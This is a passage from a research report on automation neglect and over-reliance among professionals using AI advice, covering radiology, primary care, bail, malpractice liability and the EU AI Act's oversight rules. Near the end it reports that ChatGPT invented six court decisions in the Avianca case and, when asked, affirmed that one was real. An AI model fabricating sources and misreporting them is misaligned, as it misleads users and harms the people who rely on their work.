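The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a prediction is among patients who have the condition than among those who don't. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d). The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own.

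Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient has fluid in the lungs, and the AI makes a prediction that is nine times as common in patients who do as in patients who don't. If this is new evidence, she should raise her estimate to 90 per cent. If b, the weight she gives the AI's evidence, is 0.26 instead of 1, she raises it to only 64 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "automation neglect" for following the AI less than would be best.

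Underweighting the AI's prediction cannot explain why seeing it made some estimates worse. A radiologist who weighs her own evidence properly but moves too little towards the AI still moves in the right direction, and any decision she changes is one that an ideal reasoner would also change. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for another error, and found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, even though both come largely from the same X-ray.

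An invented example shows how this can mislead. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a condition.

| Group | Patients | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| The radiologist finds the X-ray suspicious | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| The AI gives a middling score | 120 | 36 (30%) |
| Suspicious X-ray and middling score | 60 | 27 (45%) |

A radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 60 per cent. The AI then gives it a middling score. Of patients with that score, 30 per cent have the disease, compared with 20 per cent of all patients, so the score alone points towards disease. If she treats the score as separate from her own evidence and gives it full weight, she raises her estimate to 72 per cent.

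But the AI usually gives a high score to X-rays that look suspicious to her. A middling score on one of them is lower than usual, and the chance of disease is really 45 per cent, so she should have lowered her estimate. If she also underweights the AI's score, as the real radiologists did, she ends up at about 62 per cent, which is a smaller mistake but still a move in the wrong direction.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting readings according to how the AI's prediction should affect someone who ignores the overlap. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, coded as 0 or 1. The average error across the whole experiment was 0.22.

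| Predicted effect of the AI | Share of readings | Observed change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Could go either way | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Harm | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by the size of the groups, the changes cancel almost exactly, which fits the finding that the AI made no difference on average.

The researchers did not preregister this model, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. The difference matters because a mistaken idea should be easier to correct. The study also took as the correct answer the opinion of other doctors who looked at the same images and histories. The results held under several other definitions of the correct answer, but all of them relied on radiologists' opinions.

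### Which cases to give to whom

Agarwal and colleagues found it best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The AI did better than radiologists with AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, a hospital could instead let the AI decide the cases on which it was confident and give radiologists the rest, along with its predictions.

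The best division also depends on how bad it is to miss a diagnosis. The researchers used clouding of the lungs as an example and valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed case costs society less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without AI. Compared with having radiologists read every X-ray unaided, the most accurate division made fewer costly errors and saved $5 of radiologists' time per patient.

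A hospital that adopted this plan would already have the AI's prediction but would have to hide it from the patient's doctor, who might find that hard to accept. The plan also treats each condition separately, although one X-ray can show several. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they received only those that were difficult for the AI, but the researchers did not test this.

### Danish doctors and a test they already knew

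The radiologists might have given any unfamiliar source too little weight. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) examines this possibility by comparing AI advice with an established test of the same accuracy. The study surveyed 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each physician read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic, then saw a result and answered again.

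For some physicians, chosen at random, the result came from a urine dipstick, which they use routinely. For others it came from a hypothetical AI tool that drew on the patient's medical records and the dipstick. The researchers told both groups that the result would be positive in 80 per cent of infected patients and negative in 60 per cent of uninfected ones.

Physicians changed their estimates 41 per cent less in response to the AI. About a third effectively ignored it. This group practised and prescribed like the others, but worked in clinics that used less technology. Physicians were less likely to use the tool if they doubted it or disliked its lack of transparency, and more likely to use it if they recognised that it drew on more data than they had.

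The physicians who did use the AI gave its positive results about the right weight but its negative results too little. With the accuracy figures they were given, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. If a physician thinks infection is 50 per cent likely, a positive result should raise her estimate to 67 per cent and a negative one should lower it to 25 per cent. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick, but they treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative. As a result, they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

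The physicians also counted evidence twice. Seeing a positive dipstick after a positive AI result made them more likely to prescribe, even though the researchers had told them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Huang and colleagues note that this matches what Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists.

Unfamiliarity with the AI doesn't explain why the physicians discounted mainly its reassuring results. A physician could reasonably doubt an accuracy figure for a tool she had never used, when she knew from years of practice how reliable a dipstick test is. But that doubt would justify some caution about positive and negative results alike.

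### When ignoring the advice is easier

Neither experiment shows that effort caused the under-reliance, because participants had to answer every question whether or not they used the AI. But in a hospital, ignoring advice can save a lot of work. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists who used AI tools in three departments. In two of them, the radiologists found it so demanding to reconcile the AI's results with their own that they stopped considering the AI's results.

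When an AI tool's result differs from the opinion a radiologist has already formed by reading the scan, she also has to work out why.

Alert fatigue has a similar cause. Clinicians who receive many warnings begin to dismiss them, including those that matter. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research by Ancker and colleagues in which receiving large numbers of recommendations made clinicians substantially less likely to accept them. This is partly sensible, since reading 100 drug warnings is mostly wasted time if 95 are irrelevant, but a doctor who dismisses them all also misses the five relevant ones.

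The same wish to save effort can therefore lead to over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on which response is easier. We can illustrate this by adding one option to the checking model from earlier in the report. Suppose a radiologist has read a scan and is 85 per cent likely to be right, while the AI is 90 per cent likely to be right. If she checks its advice properly, her chance of being right rises to 95 per cent. A right decision is worth 100 points, but she loses 12 points for checking and 8 for changing a report.

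| Her response | AI's finding in a separate window | AI's finding already in the draft report |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 85 | 85 − 8 = 77 |
| Accept its advice | 90 − 8 = 82 | 90 |
| Check its advice | 95 − 12 = 83 | 95 − 12 = 83 |

When the AI's finding appears in a separate window, the clinician serves her own interests best by ignoring it, even though the AI is more accurate than she is. When the software has already written the finding into her report, she serves them best by signing it. Her skill, the AI's accuracy and the effort of checking are the same in both cases. In both, checking the finding would give the patient the best chance of a correct diagnosis, but she doesn't do it.

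Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to take advice if they got less of it. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions online with an AI that advised them either every time or only some of the time. The advice was always sound. Among participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, acceptance declined over the session, but it declined less when the AI advised only some of the time, and overall they accepted a larger share of the advice they got. Participants who thought they knew little tended to accept a smaller share.

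The researchers attribute the difference to the mental burden of reconciling the AI's advice with one's own view. This is plausible, but they varied how often the AI gave advice and measured the burden without varying it directly, so something else may explain the link between the burden and the difference. The "experts" rated themselves highly and may have had no professional training.

### Judges and child-protection workers

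Professionals are sometimes right to override an algorithm, but in bail decisions it is hard to tell when. A judge can hear from the defendant and read the police report, while a risk score may use only age and criminal record. However, if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have offended on release.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed methods to deal with this gap. They found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less to striking events.

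Imai and colleagues reported a Wisconsin trial in which judges received a risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score had little overall effect on their decisions. A later analysis by a team that included Imai found that following the score alone would generally have led to worse bail decisions than the judges made. Whether it helps to override a score thus depends on the court, the algorithm and what counts as a good decision.

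Child-protection workers also have information that a risk score may leave out, such as what a caller says about a child. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know the correct score, so something else about the case must have made them doubt the one they saw. In a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when workers had access to a risk score.

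Private information improves a decision only if it predicts the outcome and the algorithm has not already used it. The clinical histories in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment met both conditions, but a defendant's sullen manner in court may meet neither.

### The argument for leaving the professional out

If professionals handle good advice badly, perhaps they should not handle it at all. The argument has four premises:

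1. The AI alone does a task better than the professional alone.
2. The AI alone also does it better than the professional with the AI.
3. Training or better design will not close that gap.
4. Doing better on the task, as studies measure it, means better results for the patient.

From these it follows that the AI should do the task without the professional.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), published in JAMA, argues that AI is close to outperforming physicians, even those who use AI, at five kinds of mental work. These are questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Two of the paper's four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI, according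 to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence that AI does better than physicians comes from simulations, and that physicians still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists working on 302 of those cases did so in 15.9 per cent. In another study, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many difficult cases as physicians did, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In practice, physicians have all three, and most of their patients are less puzzling.

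The evidence cited for the claim that AI does better alone than with a person includes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved the results when the people were better than the AI, but worsened the AI's results when the AI was better. The evidence also includes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did no better overall than the AI alone. Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician, writes in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that clinicians in an analysis of 52 studies did seven percentage points better with AI than without it, and that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

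In two experiments with language models, the gap between physicians using AI and the AI alone differed widely. McDuff and colleagues had physicians list up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases. The right one was on the list in 44.4 per cent of cases without the AI, 51.7 per cent with it, and 59.1 per cent when the AI worked alone. In a study of treatment decisions by Goh and colleagues, physicians scored 35.7 per cent without AI and 43.0 per cent with it, and the AI alone scored 43.7 per cent. The physicians in the first study failed to use much of what the AI offered, but those in the second did practically as well as the AI alone.

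Meta-analyses from 2026 provide evidence that AI helps doctors, but little evidence about whether doctors improve on AI working alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two of them, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Both found that clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the benefit varied and the studies were often at risk of bias.

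An AI that does better than the pair on average may not do better on every kind of case. Agarwal and colleagues' results support leaving the radiologist out only where the AI is confident, a narrower conclusion than Emanuel and colleagues draw.

Emanuel and colleagues expect the gap to grow, because AI is improving and physicians may lose skill as they use it. They also point to a widespread tendency to distrust algorithms, which is strongest among experts. They cite chess as a precedent, where computers beat the best human player in 1997 and by 2017 also beat teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the position, while a diagnostic AI may have no record that a patient has stopped taking her tablets. A physician who knows this can still contribute, provided she otherwise uses the AI's advice well.

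The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, replies in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test, and that physicians must remain involved because people are receiving care. The AMA's framework for the use of AI lists human connection and clinical judgement among physicians' lasting responsibilities.

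This objection only partly applies, since Emanuel and colleagues limit their claim to mental tasks and accept that surgery and other physical procedures still need people. Whyte also asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, but their reluctance doesn't show which care is safer. The AMA also represents the profession whose work is at stake. The objection is stronger against the assumption that doing better on a measured task means better care, because a correct diagnosis does little to help a patient who can't afford the treatment or doesn't want it.

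### A trial in Kenyan clinics

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji makes a related objection to the JAMA article. He argues that hospitals have spent decades improving things that are easy to measure and have learned that patients do not always benefit. He cites a trial in Kenya as an example.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them a tool based on GPT-4o, which read their notes during a consultation and commented on the diagnosis and treatment without being asked. It showed a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. The other 51 used the same record system without the tool.

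Reviewers rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinical officer had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is likely to be modest, with an effect between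 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Among patients with a fever, for example, officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly. Care may also have improved in ways that a 14-day measure could not detect, since about 98 per cent of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. A few such cases would barely change the overall failure rate, even though they would matter a great deal to the families.

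The officers also left much of the advice unused. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 alerts, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's response justified in only 284. Some officers may have known things about a patient that were not in the notes, so neither the tool nor the reviewers could take them into account. Others may have been short of time. Half of all consultations lasted 11 minutes or less, and acting on an alert can mean another test or a longer conversation.

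Emanuel and colleagues could argue that patients would have done better if the officers had followed more of the advice. Ranji could reply that better decisions on paper had already failed to produce a clear benefit. The trial can't settle this disagreement because no group of patients was treated on the AI's advice alone. Even those patients would have needed someone to examine them, since the tool could use only what an officer had seen, heard and typed.

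## What accountability and liability do to reliance

The clinical officers in Nairobi remained responsible for their patients whether they followed an alert or ignored it. People often argue that such responsibility keeps professionals careful, so that a radiologist who could be sued over a missed bleed will check the software's output properly.

The argument assumes that harm to the patient matters to the radiologist, either because she cares about the patient or because she will suffer for it herself. It also assumes that somebody will discover the error and blame her for it, but blame her less if she checked. Finally, it assumes that a radiologist who worries about making a mistake will check in a way that finds it.

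### Higher stakes and longer deliberation

Paying people more for correct answers reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found the opposite with a task that was harder to check. The analysis covered 52 online participants, who looked at X-rays of imaginary creatures and decided whether each had an invented bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then judged them again with an AI that was right on 28 of them.

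In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants would begin to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, its treatment was invasive, and participants would begin to lose a £4.50 bonus below 90 per cent. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

With AI advice, the raised-stakes group took longer over each image but was no more accurate, and it made more errors on the images the AI got wrong. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 33 per cent of the time in the raised-stakes group and 42 per cent of the time in the other group (p = 0.054).

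Johnson concludes that participants in the raised-stakes group deferred to wrong advice more the longer they deliberated, but the published estimates do not quite support this. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer. That link was weaker or absent in the raised-stakes group, but it does not seem to have reversed. Both groups also rated the task equally important, so the raised stakes may not have felt much higher.

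The mazes may differ because checking settled the question there, while someone who keeps studying an ambiguous image may only become less sure of her answer. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may then defer to the AI, possibly because this spreads the responsibility.

### Who suffers from an error, and who finds it

Radiologists have reason to worry about being sued for diagnostic errors. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors featured in 71.3 per cent of radiology claims, against 27.6 per cent in other specialties, and payments in radiology cases since 2010 averaged $344,197. Insurers usually pay these sums, but a lawsuit can still damage a doctor's reputation and cause years of distress.

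Doctors also expect to take the blame when an AI is involved. One psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a colleague who left a decision to the machine and whose patient then died by suicide: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." The study's participants were wary of the legal risk of going against an AI's recommendation. A doctor in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, signed the treatment orders but wondered how much of the blame for wrong advice belonged to the developers.

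Some errors are much more likely to be discovered than others. A missed brain bleed often becomes obvious when the patient deteriorates. An unnecessary scan or biopsy comes back clear, and the patient may be grateful for it. A recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant will probably never find out, and neither will anyone else. Fear of discovery therefore gives doctors more reason to avoid missing a disease than to avoid a false alarm, and it gives recruiters little reason to check rejections.

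### What malpractice law asks of a doctor

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby injured her (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A wrong diagnosis is not in itself a breach. Courts used to compare the doctor's conduct closely with customary practice, but now tend to ask what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances.

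The general standard does not specify how much weight a reasonable doctor gives to an AI, so jurors and experts have to decide. American courts usually leave the question to lay jurors, who hear experts chosen by each side. German judges rely heavily on independent experts appointed by the court.

### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might decide lawsuits against radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two such cases. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest, treatment was delayed, and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an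 AI, whether the AI had detected the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
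| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every case. Participants blamed her most when she had disagreed with an AI that was right, and telling them the AI's error rates made them more lenient. Bernstein thinks people often assume AI is always right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

In a second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, the same team tested whether the radiologist's way of working makes a difference. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case used in the experiment. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient then receives t-PA, a drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible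 brain damage.

Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others read that she had interpreted it once without the AI and again after seeing the flag, reaching the same conclusion both times. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, about 75 per cent of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, compared with 53 per cent (74 of 140) when she had interpreted it twice. AJMC notes that the second figure is close to the figure for a radiologist who never used AI.

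Checking can therefore lower blame even when it fails to find the error. But the participants knew only how many times the radiologist had read the scan, not how carefully. A hurried first reading would protect her as well as a thorough one if nobody asked about it later. The experiment also changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist formed her first opinion without the AI. Jurors might have been less forgiving if both readings had come after the flag.

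AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the possible explanation that a single reading looks like passive deference to the AI. This fits the case poorly, because the radiologist who read the scan only once had overruled the AI. Jurors may have thought that someone who contradicts an AI should take a second look.

### The incentive to agree

Two readings take longer than one. A radiologist can avoid the risk of overruling a correct flag by reporting whatever the AI flags. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," says Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He adds that reporting every flag leads to anxiety and further tests for patients.

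Suppose a missed bleed is 20 times as bad for patients as an unnecessary follow-up. Under the biopsy rule from the section on measurement, a radiologist who considers only patients' interests should act on a flag if the chance of a bleed exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8 per cent. If the prospect of a lawsuit for overruling the AI makes a miss seem twice as bad to her, her threshold falls to 1 ÷ 41, or 2.4 per cent. She will then order follow-ups for flagged patients with a 3 or 4 per cent chance of a bleed, who would on balance do better without them.

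Participants were no harsher on a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed than on one who missed it working alone, and they were much more lenient when they knew that the AI's all-clears were rarely wrong. Liability may therefore push radiologists to accept flags without giving them any extra reason to search unflagged scans, where the risk is an omission error.

This is still an inference about radiologists from other people's opinions, because neither experiment observed a radiologist deciding whether to follow an AI. Participants read a short description online and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together before reaching a verdict. According to Penn State, the researchers used invented cases because most malpractice cases settle out of court or take years to litigate. Settlements still depend partly on what each side expects a jury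 to do.

### Blame for following wrong advice

Doctors would have less incentive to agree with AI advice if jurors punished them just as severely for following it when it was wrong. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with about 2,000 US adults, 1,356 of whom were included in the analysis. In each scenario, an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

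Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. Higher numbers mean less blame.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
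| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' rating for accepting the unusual dose as 60.07, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

The 2020 experiment compared doctors who accepted wrong advice with doctors who rejected good advice. People judged those who followed the harmful advice more favourably.

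A doctor who rejects a standard recommendation also gives an unusual dose, so the rows don't separate blame for rejecting the advice from blame for the dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose does. In 2020, the AI's support raised the rating of the unusual dose from 3.87 to 5.09 and that of the standard dose from 4.55 to 5.77, a gain of 1.22 points each time. In 2023, the gain for US adults was only 0.42 points for either dose. Tacconelli and colleagues treat the later result as a replication because the pattern is the same, but agreement with the AI protected doctors far less than in 2020.

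Among German physicians, the AI's support raised ratings of the unusual dose by 0.76 points and ratings of the standard dose by 0.24. They were also the most lenient group overall, which matters because German courts appoint physicians as experts.

These ratings don't show what jurors think of a doctor who accepts wrong advice without checking it, because the scenarios don't describe how much effort she put into her decision. Accepting bad advice may also lead to more lawsuits because it harms more patients, even if the doctor is more likely to win each suit. Tobia and colleagues distinguish between the chance of harm and the chance of liability once harm has happened.

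Following an AI also shifts less responsibility away from the person than following a colleague might. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine a bank employee who handled loans with either an AI or another person. The team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and it was unclear who had caused it. In four experiments with about 1,800 participants, people assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being the employee. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has little autonomy. They did not preregister the experiments.

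*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a much smaller difference in the same direction. When someone followed selfish advice, the average score for responsibility shifted to the adviser was 35.7 for an AI and 37.8 for a human. These findings are compatible with the chemotherapy results, since agreement with an AI can make a decision look more reasonable while leaving the doctor responsible for it.

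### Dividing responsibility between doctor and AI

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) tested whether doctors use advice differently when told how much of the responsibility is theirs. In the experiment, 96 licensed physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if the two disagreed.

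Each of the four groups had 24 physicians. The first group received no statement about responsibility. The second read that the physician was fully responsible, and the third that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. In the fourth, "dynamic" group, the system drew attention to the physician's responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The last column of the table shows the gap between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

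| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians who read that they were fully responsible did no better than those who read no such statement. This is perhaps only weak evidence against the idea that more responsibility produces better checking. Most doctors already assume they are responsible, so they may have learned nothing new from the statement.

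Sharing responsibility may have done harm. Physicians in that group were less accurate than those in the group without a statement, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). Their confidence also matched their accuracy clearly less well. Liu and Wu suggest that the physicians felt less responsible and left some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

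The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI more and revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, with no significant difference between them. All four groups started with similar accuracy, but the dynamic group finished 22 percentage points ahead of the equal group, which suggests that its members revised the right diagnoses. Liu and Wu do not separate good revisions from bad ones, so RAIR and RSR are unknown.

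The reminder may have worked because of its message about responsibility, or because it interrupted physicians when one of the two answers was probably wrong. A reminder to look again that didn't mention responsibility might have worked as well. The physicians also faced no real liability. Liu and Wu warn that such prompts could lose their effect if physicians see them every day.

### Being accountable and feeling accountable

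Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reached a similar result decades earlier in research on automation bias. They had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this accountability had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, and feeling accountable may not have caused the extra care, since careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

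In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than other students. Students in a laboratory normally don't have to answer for their mistakes, whereas airline pilots and doctors already do. Holding people accountable may therefore help mainly when they weren't accountable before.

Accountability can also encourage people to please whoever will judge them. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. For example, a radiologist who expects jurors to side with the AI has a reason to agree with it whatever the scan shows.

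In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more than those who received only general information, but those who read that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

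In the checking model, the warning lowered participants' estimate of p, the chance that the advice was right. The reminder of responsibility could only raise V, the value of a correct decision. Raising V has little effect on someone already sure the advice is right.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Some lawyers have submitted fictitious court decisions, which is hard to explain if personal stakes make professionals careful. In 2023, two lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief in New York that cited six decisions ChatGPT had invented, although looking up a decision in a legal database takes a few minutes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and newspapers around the world reported the story.

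The personal consequences were serious, and discovery was likely because opposing lawyers and the judge both have reason to look up the cases a lawyer cites. Checking the cases would have prevented the blame that followed. Nearly every condition of the stakes argument was met, except for a suspicion that the cases might not exist. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, told the court that he had not known it could invent cases. He had asked the program whether one of them was real and accepted its answer that it was.

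The checking model predicts this behaviour, because a lawyer who is certain that a case exists has no reason to look it up, even when her career is at stake.

This explanation is less convincing for lawyers who did the same after the Avianca case became famous. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, which listed several hundred by late 2025. It includes cases of people who represented themselves, and it covers only cases where a court noticed the problem. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the count does not measure how often lawyers fail to check. The threatened penalties have also become more severe. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned lawyers that citing fictitious cases could lead to proceedings for contempt of court or, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

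Some of the later lawyers may have known that language models invent cases but not expected it to happen in the brief in front of them. Others may have been short of time or assumed that a colleague had checked. Checking was even easier for the students in Skitka's simulated cockpit, who needed only to glance at a gauge rather than look up a case. Only one student followed none of the six wrong directives, and 23 per cent followed all of them.

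### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

The obligation does not yet apply. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Under the original Act, those products included many medical devices.

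*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that formal oversight does not guarantee independent judgement. A psychiatrist may remain liable for a decision yet defer to a risk score that she finds hard to challenge. Article 14 could make this worse if hospitals treat her signature as proof that someone oversaw the system.

The awareness requirement resembles Kupfer and colleagues' warning about errors, which increased checking. But a doctor who knows that an AI sometimes fails may still not recognize when it has failed on a particular patient. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, flawed recommendations misled physicians who had been trained to evaluate a language model's output.

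## Measures that make professionals check advice

Researchers have tried to help professionals catch an AI's errors by changing what the professionals see and when. Some designs make advice easier to check, or harder to accept without thinking. Others change how much professionals trust the AI in a particular case, or reduce the amount of advice they have to check.

Making checking easier or unavoidable also tests the two main explanations of reliance. If professionals accept wrong advice because checking takes too much effort, either change should lead them to accept less of it. If they accept it because they have more confidence in the AI than in themselves, neither change should help much.

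### Deciding before seeing the advice

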